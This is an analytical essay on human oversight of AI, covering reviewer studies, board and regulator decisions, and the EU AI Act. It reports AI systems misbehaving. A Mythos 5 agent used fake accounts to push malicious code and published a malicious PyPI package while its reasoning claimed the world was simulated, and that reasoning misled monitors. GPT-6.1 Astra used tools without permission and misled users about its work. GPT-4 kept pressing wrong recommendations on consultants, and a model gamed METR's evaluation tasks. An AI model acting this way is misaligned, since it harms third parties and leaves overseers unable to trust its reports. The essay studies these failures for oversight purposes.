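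In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of XZ Utils containing a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached most of the Linux versions that businesses rely on. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many people suspect that the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation, but this is unproven.

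Collin gave the attacker the power to approve changes, so by 2024 the attacker was the gatekeeper, and Collin never had to approve an obviously suspicious change from a stranger. Each step looked sensible at the time because Collin was an overworked volunteer who had found a competent helper with a good record. The Mythos 5 agent, by contrast, had a new account and no history with the project, and it needed a quick decision. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that maintainers can resist a patient attacker. An agent could in principle build up trust for years, perhaps in many projects at once, but nobody has documented one doing so. All the activity AISI found took place over four days.

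In both cases, an outsider found the malicious code by observing what it did. Freund measured a delay, and the bystander ran a script in isolation. Neither relied on the contributor's description of the code or on what other accounts said about it.

### Confident reviewers who miss defects

These two cases can't show how often reviewers overlook a problem when nobody points it out. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people who knew Python. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions, and could inspect, test and edit the agent's code before handing it in. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two the code passed the check but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. Participants were warned in the instructions that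 the check covered only basic functionality.

Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed in the code they handed in. In 34 of those 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had made some effort to review the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one thing beyond running the required check. The 43 failures happened at different stages:

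| Where the review went wrong | Defects missed or left unfixed |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required check | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not realise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

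In one task, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal the defect. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. To think of that test, they had to consider what could go wrong with this particular function.

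More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects, although the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Feedback helped too. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Their confidence hardly changed.

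A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may be due to chance. If the effect does fade this quickly, an organisation that plants errors to keep its reviewers alert will have to plant them often.

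The 61% failure rate is not an estimate for professional code review, because most participants had intermediate skills, the tasks had no real consequences, and the share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The result for confidence is more useful, because organisations often rely on a reviewer saying the work looks fine. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide than their confidence, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Asking reviewers which requirements they tested and how would probably be better still.

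### A better display

Reviewers might do better if they could see more clearly what the agent had done. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design a display that would help. Their agent, Magentic-UI, answers questions by browsing the web, and its standard display is a long list of steps with screenshots. In an early study, people using it to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes got the wrong result in 10 of 12 attempts.

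The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and a green tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. Twelve employees of a large technology company then judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They judged four answers with each display, and two of each four were wrong.

Accuracy was 72.9% with the standard display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The study had too few participants to rule out a real improvement. But its figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

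When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the standard one. The green ticks may have contributed. They were based on the agent's own account of its work, so the display showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Participants did find errors faster with the new display, taking about 230 seconds instead of 271 to correctly reject an answer. That helps someone with many answers to check, as long as the extra confidence doesn't lead them to check less.

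### Asking the system about its own work

A study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group suggests that it can go badly when a reviewer with doubts questions the system. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how the consultants used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers, who included Kate Kellogg of MIT, recorded 4,339 prompts and classified the model's attempts to persuade the consultants.

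When the consultants questioned a recommendation, the model first gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its reasoning and its rapport with them. It sometimes defended recommendations that were wrong.

A model should defend a correct answer, but its defence of a wrong one looks much the same, so a reviewer can learn little from its persistence. One of the researchers, Steven Randazzo, thinks people may accept an answer because they are "beaten down". The recorded tactics alone can't show how often this happened, and newer models may respond differently to a challenge.

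The researchers advise people to check facts outside the conversation and to have a second model criticise the first one's output. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment instead asked the coding agent to check its own code. That can be worthwhile if the reviewer understands which tests the agent ran and what they left out, but otherwise the reviewer has only a second statement from the same source.

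### Evidence shaped by the system under review

A safety evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion about a model without discussing it with the model, because most of the evidence comes from the model's behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

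Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test. Counting these attempts as failures gives the low figure, and counting them as successes gives the high one. Neither is clearly right, because cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly.

The range is so wide because METR finds the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A simplified version of the curve is:

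chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.7)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and 0.7 is an illustrative value for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a 16-hour task, a horizon of 11.3 hours gives a 44% chance of success, and a horizon of 270 hours gives 88%. If the model cheats on many of the longest tasks, how those runs are scored could alone move the estimate between 44% and 88%. METR did not regard its figures as robust. An executive who saw only one estimate in a staff summary would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

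A model's written account of its reasoning can also mislead evaluators. During other tests in 2026, several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems because a test environment that should have been isolated was connected to the internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. On 30 July, Anthropic said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic based this on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated.

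In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic attributes the mistake to its haste to disclose the incidents. It also had a commercial interest in the milder explanation, though I found no sign that this influenced the first report. Either way, experts with access to the full transcripts had accepted the model's own excuse.

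The researchers changed their minds after testing the excuse. They restarted the run from various points with edited evidence and watched what the model did. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same evidence, without the preceding events, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, which suggests that the original's commitment to its task had distorted its judgement.

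The model's reasoning similarly misled new monitors that Anthropic was testing. These monitors read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour in its tests. These results support the decision to hide an agent's explanations from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, though a monitor that sees no reasoning may fail to spot a plan before the agent acts on it.

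People can't do all of this reviewing themselves. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts that contained another one. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. But if the reviewing model shares a blind spot with the models it reviews, the people relying on its report have no easy way to find out.

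Tests before release can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's audits did not reveal misbehaviour this severe, partly because the company had never tested models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. In a test of this kind that it has since built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

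That apparent progress is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Their behaviour in a simulation may not predict what they would do to real people. A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in the GitHub case because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. A safety reviewer deciding whether to recommend a release would need to know which, because only improvements from training would carry over to ordinary use.

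Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model wrote in its reasoning that nothing was real. This will sometimes count against a model that would have behaved well outside the test. But otherwise a model could excuse almost anything it did in a simulation, and evaluators do much of their work in simulations.

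## Company boards and release decisions

Safety reviewers usually report to executives, who decide whether to release a model, and a board oversees the executives. At OpenAI and Anthropic, these leaders have sometimes yielded to pressure over safety and control and sometimes resisted it. When they yielded, the main causes were money, competition and staff loyalty. There is no public evidence that an AI system persuaded any of them.

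### Whether a board is a gatekeeper

A chief executive is a gatekeeper, as defined in the box, if staff need their approval to release a model. A board usually isn't, because a release goes ahead without a board vote unless the company's rules require one. Directors are therefore usually on the loop rather than in it.

Refusing is harder for a board than for the guard, because the board has to act to stop a release. Its strongest way to do so, removing the chief executive, may wreck the company. Some boards or their committees can veto a single release, which is much closer to the guard's power. A board can also change the safety policy that tells executives what to refuse. If it weakens the policy, executives may approve models that the old version would have stopped, without having to ask the board.

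### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI and had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

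OpenAI's directors gave way to pressure because the staff could rebuild the company inside Microsoft, bypassing the board and leaving it in charge of very little. The directors' own pay was not the reason, since the independent directors held no shares in OpenAI. A gatekeeper who can't be bribed may still give in if others can bypass them.

One director, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, did change his mind. Three days after voting to remove Altman, he said he deeply regretted it and signed the employees' letter. His colleagues may have persuaded him, or he may have feared that the company would collapse.

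People disagree about whether the board was wrong to reverse itself. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in 2024 that the board had removed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, and that his conduct had not required removal. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misdescribed the company's safety processes to it. If so, deception had weakened the board's oversight well before the pressure began. The directors were not deciding whether to release a model, so the episode is better evidence that a board may be unable to use its strongest power, removing the chief executive, than that boards approve dangerous systems.

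### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out what safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if those safeguards weren't ready. This was a weak precommitment because the board could change the policy.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and regular reports about the risks of the company's models.

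Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that a company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements alone, and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to need them. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The exception for close races is also a problem, because a promise to pause matters most when a company has much to lose by pausing, as it does in a close race.

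This case is hard to classify as either pressure or persuasion, because Anthropic's main argument is about pressure from its rivals and would not apply without them. If the argument is sound, the board may not have failed. But people made the argument, and the company stood to gain from accepting it, which is a reason to want a second opinion.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of such training until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

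It paused again in September, this time stopping most training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a day before its annual developer conference. In The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) adds that OpenAI had designed the model to persist when it met obstacles. In tests, it tried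 to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more likely to mislead users about its work. OpenAI may train the underlying model further, so it could still release a later version.

In this case the check worked before customers had the model. But refusing was easier than usual, because OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had a strong product, and the Hugging Face break-in had already attracted investigators and bad publicity. Pressure can push a gatekeeper towards refusing as well as approving, but pressure from investigators and bad publicity may not last.

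Another difference is that nearly all staff opposed the board's decision in 2023, while in 2026 the company's own testers supplied the reasons to refuse. Jain explained the decision in public, and there is no sign that the directors had to overrule the executives. Outsiders can't count the releases that executives approved despite worrying results, so these cases don't show how often companies refuse a release after such results.

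### Anthropic after its stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). At the opening ceremony, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident the systems were safe. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) put the company's value at $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading.

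Anthropic's filings look more cautious. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The reasoning behind version 3.0 of its policy is similar.

Legal experts told NPR that shareholders' demands could affect decisions such as delaying a risky model. Employees also have a large stake in these decisions. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, an average of nearly $44 million each, though surely not in equal shares. A delay that took 5% off the share price would cost them an average of about $2.2 million each on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which should weaken their incentive to avoid a delay.

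### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main protection against such pressure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, the Trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four founders can decide how to cast that block.

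The Trust's board majority depends on a seat it does not fully control. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains that the Trust elects three of the seven directors outright, and shareholders, including the founders, elect another three. The Trust helps nominate the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control.

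Suppose the trustees want to delay a model and the chief executive refuses. They can't order the delay, and as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, they can't dismiss him directly either. They can replace their three directors with people who favour the delay. But if the other three side with the chief executive, the seventh director decides, and the trustees can't replace that person without the committee's consent, so they could lose the vote 4 to 3.

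Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The Trust's formal power therefore helps the founders limit its influence in practice.

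The Trust had not used all of its power before the listing either. In October, the LessWrong member loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the four board seats the Trust fills was vacant. This left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking any tie.

The founders can also abolish the Trust, but only if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, so any one founder can block the move. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over a release, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". OpenAI's staff did something similar in 2023 by threatening to leave.

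Outside investors have much less power and can't outvote the founders, so a falling share price can't by itself force out a chief executive who delays a model. The structure protects the company better against its shareholders than against its founders. That could change as founders leave. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a process begins that ends their special vote 450 days later, while the Trust can keep its seats.

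### How OpenAI's structure compares

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints and can remove the directors of the company that builds and sells the models. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release. This power is more direct than any the Trust has, because the committee doesn't need to replace directors and hope they vote the right way. However, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so in a dispute the Foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves.

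| Body | What it can do | Who can overrule or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoint and remove the company's directors | It chooses its own successors, under the supervision of two state attorneys general |
| OpenAI's safety and security committee | Require safeguards or halt a release | The Foundation's board chooses its members |
| Anthropic's Trust | Elect and remove three directors, and help nominate a seventh | All seven founders with a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve it |
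| Anthropic's founders | Cast 50.1% of general shareholder votes | Outside shareholders can't outvote them |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Examine internal systems and publish findings | Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can require redactions |

Even with these rules in place, most of the staff could threaten to resign, as they did in 2023. A committee with a clear legal right to halt a release might still decide that the company would not survive a halt.

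### Summaries, staff and AI

Directors rely on summaries from managers who may want the release, and AI systems increasingly help produce the work those summaries describe. An AI system could therefore influence a board without speaking to a director, for example by leaving a bad result out of a report that a busy employee passes on.

There seems to be no documented case of an AI influencing a board's release decision, and no experiment that measures it. The closest evidence concerns people below board level. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to misreport its work could distort a summary, but OpenAI's testers found it. When consultants questioned GPT-4's conclusions, it kept producing new arguments for them, but the consultants were working on an invented case and had no release to approve.

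Researchers could test the idea by giving two groups of experienced directors summaries of the same safety results, one written by a person and the other by an AI system with a hidden reason to favour release. If the second group approved release more often, the researchers would need to check whether the AI system had argued well or left things out, because those failures have different remedies.

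AI may also affect boards in a simpler way, by giving them less time. The Los Angeles Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely because of help from AI. If major models arrive twice as often and the board doesn't meet more often, directors have half as much time to consider each one.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators can give directors information that management doesn't write. In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed such evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. That month, both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on outside checks.

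Evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model may do serious harm while staff are using it internally, and because much of the risk depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its point about timing.

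Outside review had some influence even before this. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems that automate research, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what was removed.

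Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review, so SecureBio has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is reviewing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but the company still chooses which evaluators get access.

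OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Evaluators with good access can make it much harder for management to mislead a board, whether accidentally or deliberately. They can do little about a board that understands the danger but fears losing staff or the company's lead. Evaluators aren't gatekeepers, because a company can release a model without their agreement. If METR reports that a model is unsafe and the directors release it anyway, METR can only tell the public.

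## Regulators and laws that require human oversight

If a company's directors release a model that its evaluators think is unsafe, a government may be the only body that can still stop them. Officials are mostly on the loop, so the model stays on sale unless they act. Harm can therefore happen if an official just hesitates, whereas the guard in the box game has to say yes before anything bad happens.

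Some laws also require companies and agencies that use AI to have a person oversee the system. These laws protect people only if the overseer can do the job.

### How capture works

A regulator or other overseer is captured when it drifts towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). To meet it, regulation must repeatedly favour the industry over the public, and the industry must have brought this about on purpose. A regulator that agrees with a company isn't necessarily captured, because the company may be right.

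Regulators can be captured through material interest. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Politicians get votes and money, and the industry gets subsidies or rules that keep out competitors. This is more like bribing the guard, which Yudkowsky's rules forbid, than persuading him. The official doesn't have to believe the company's case, so a better argument from its critics may not change his decision. Stigler's theory also implies that capture may lead a regulator to write more rules. A large AI company might welcome an expensive safety requirement that smaller rivals can't afford.

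Regulators also depend on the industry for information. A company knows how its model behaved in testing and which safeguards failed, while an official may know only what the company reports. The guard is in much the same position, since the AI player supplies the result of every test. But a government can authorize its officials to demand documents and run their own tests, and it can hire people who understand the results. If a company hides a bad result from an official without that authority, oversight fails because the official was deceived, and a more stubborn official would have been deceived too.

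The legal scholar James Kwak described a subtler route in "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis", a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book. Regulators may adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire them as higher in status or know them socially. Of the three routes, this is the closest to losing the box game, because the official takes no money and sincerely comes to agree. However, who makes the argument matters more than its content, and the agreement develops over years of contact instead of in one conversation. Consulting colleagues would help the guard, but it helps an official less if the whole agency has the same background and friends, because their errors would then be highly correlated.

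### Evidence of influence on AI policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Agenda-setting came up as a route of industry influence in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, information management in nine and cultural capture through status in seven. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would leave AI with weak rules, no rules or rules that put too much weight on some goals. The interviews show which routes a few people close to the process think are important, but not how much any route changed a law.

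A company that sets the agenda can keep a question from reaching officials at all, so nobody has to argue about it. The box game has no equivalent, because both players know that the question is whether to release the AI.

The clearest recent case of heavy lobbying involves Nvidia, the leading maker of advanced AI chips, which the United States restricts from sale to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Commerce agents had also spent months investigating one of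 Nvidia's major customers, Megaspeed, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

The case looks like influence through a personal relationship. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family affected his decisions, which would be influence through material interest. But the case does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's test. A favourable decision after months of lobbying doesn't prove that the lobbying caused it, because the administration may have wanted the sales for its own reasons.

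The same department has also acted quickly against a company's interests. In June 2026, it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. Here the department did not have to rely on the developer to report the problem. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

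There is very little evidence on whether arguments written by AI persuade officials. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by people and some by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points lower. A reply doesn't show that a legislator's vote changed, and an assistant may have written it. The result suggests a different danger, that one person could send thousands of plausible letters and mislead a legislator about what voters want. This deception could work even if the letters were not persuasive.

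### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and safety components of some products, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside this category, so the Act's oversight rule doesn't cover most users who click through permission prompts.

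Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that develops a system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output
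- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For some biometric identification, two people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The last two items on the list give overseers the power to change what happens, and the items about understanding and interpretation give them the knowledge to use it. Article 14 does much less to keep overseers attentive. It requires only that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, and someone who is aware of it can still approve requests without reading them after reviewing dozens.

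Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find several problems with this part of the law. The duty falls on the provider, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many of the causes of automation bias. These include how many cases an overseer handles in a day, how much training they get and whether they answer for the outcome. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think providers may treat adding a notice to the instructions as enough to meet their duty.

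The rule would also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely shows that an overseer was biased. Suppose that 5% of a system's outputs are wrong and a careful overseer would override exactly those. Even this overseer will sometimes approve a long run of outputs because none of them happens to be wrong. The chance of approving 59 in a row is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

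An inspector would need to see about 59 consecutive approvals before becoming suspicious of an overseer at the usual 5% significance level, and would also have to know that 5% of the outputs were wrong. For many decisions, such as whether to hire someone, nobody knows the right answer even afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on experts, who could examine an overseer's working conditions or check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

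Article 14 names only excessive reliance on AI, so a provider might also design its system to make overseers override it too often. Wachowiak and colleagues measured this problem when their warden made people suspicious of honest advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error so that humans would keep making the decisions.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for areas such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, no regulator can test how much Article 14 requires.

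### Green's case against oversight mandates

The best-known critic of such laws wrote before the AI Act was finished. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument runs as follows:

1. These policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.
2. The evidence suggests that they can't do what the policies require.
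3. A requirement for oversight therefore makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without fixing it, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.
4. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as the main safeguard.

The third step is the most original. Green thinks this check can do harm by leading an agency to adopt an algorithm it should have rejected, even though a weak check is normally better than none.

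Whether imperfect human review helps or harms claimants can depend on whether an agency would have adopted an algorithm without it. In an invented example, an agency is considering an algorithm that would get 1,000 of 10,000 benefit claims wrong. It assumes that human reviewers will catch 90% of the errors, leaving 100, and adopts the algorithm. The reviewers catch only 40%, about the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, so 600 errors remain. If the agency's staff used to make 400 errors without the algorithm, claimants are now worse off because the agency relied on the promise of human review. But if the agency would have adopted the algorithm anyway, the reviewers have prevented 400 errors.

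Whether an oversight rule does harm therefore depends on how often it leads people to adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected. A survey of policies can't measure that, but it seems likely to happen sometimes, because promising that a person will check every decision is an easy way to answer critics.

One reply is that the second step is too strong, because how well people oversee a system depends heavily on the conditions. In the experiments on approval prompts and code review, people did better with more informative prompts and with feedback on their mistakes. A law could require those conditions as well as a human overseer. Laux and Ruschemeier, who cite Green but don't set out to answer him, take roughly this approach. They argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 should oblige providers to reduce automation bias, not just mention it, and that technical standards should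 refer to the latest research.

Green could accept much of this. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. So he and the defenders of better oversight disagree less about what people can do than about who has to prove they can do it, and when. His approach has the advantage here because refusing a system is much easier before an agency depends on it.

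Another reply is that a human overseer can do more than catch errors. A person can also hear an appeal and explain a decision to someone it has hurt. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but a reviewer who approves everything after a few seconds can't explain much either.

Green's alternative also relies on gatekeepers who can be persuaded. Its second stage requires democratic public review and approval of the agency's justification before the agency can adopt the algorithm. A vendor can lobby the reviewers, withhold information from them or win them over. They are still better placed than an overseer who handles hundreds of cases a week, because they make one decision in public and can hear from the vendor's critics. But moving the decision to them mainly protects against inattention, and it may leave the public more exposed to capture.

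### How much current measures leave to discretion

Newer measures for the most powerful models differ in how much they leave to the judgement of a company or an official.

| Measure | What it fixes in advance | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing enforceable | Companies decide which controls to adopt and which auditors to use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Companies decide what their plans contain |
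| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits every year | Auditors judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Providers must document their models, and the makers of the riskiest must assess and reduce the dangers | The Commission decides whether to investigate, fine or restrict |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress | Companies must keep the ability to shut a system down | Homeland Security decides whether to order a shutdown |

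Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, names no supervising agency, sets no standards for auditors and does not require companies to publish the results.

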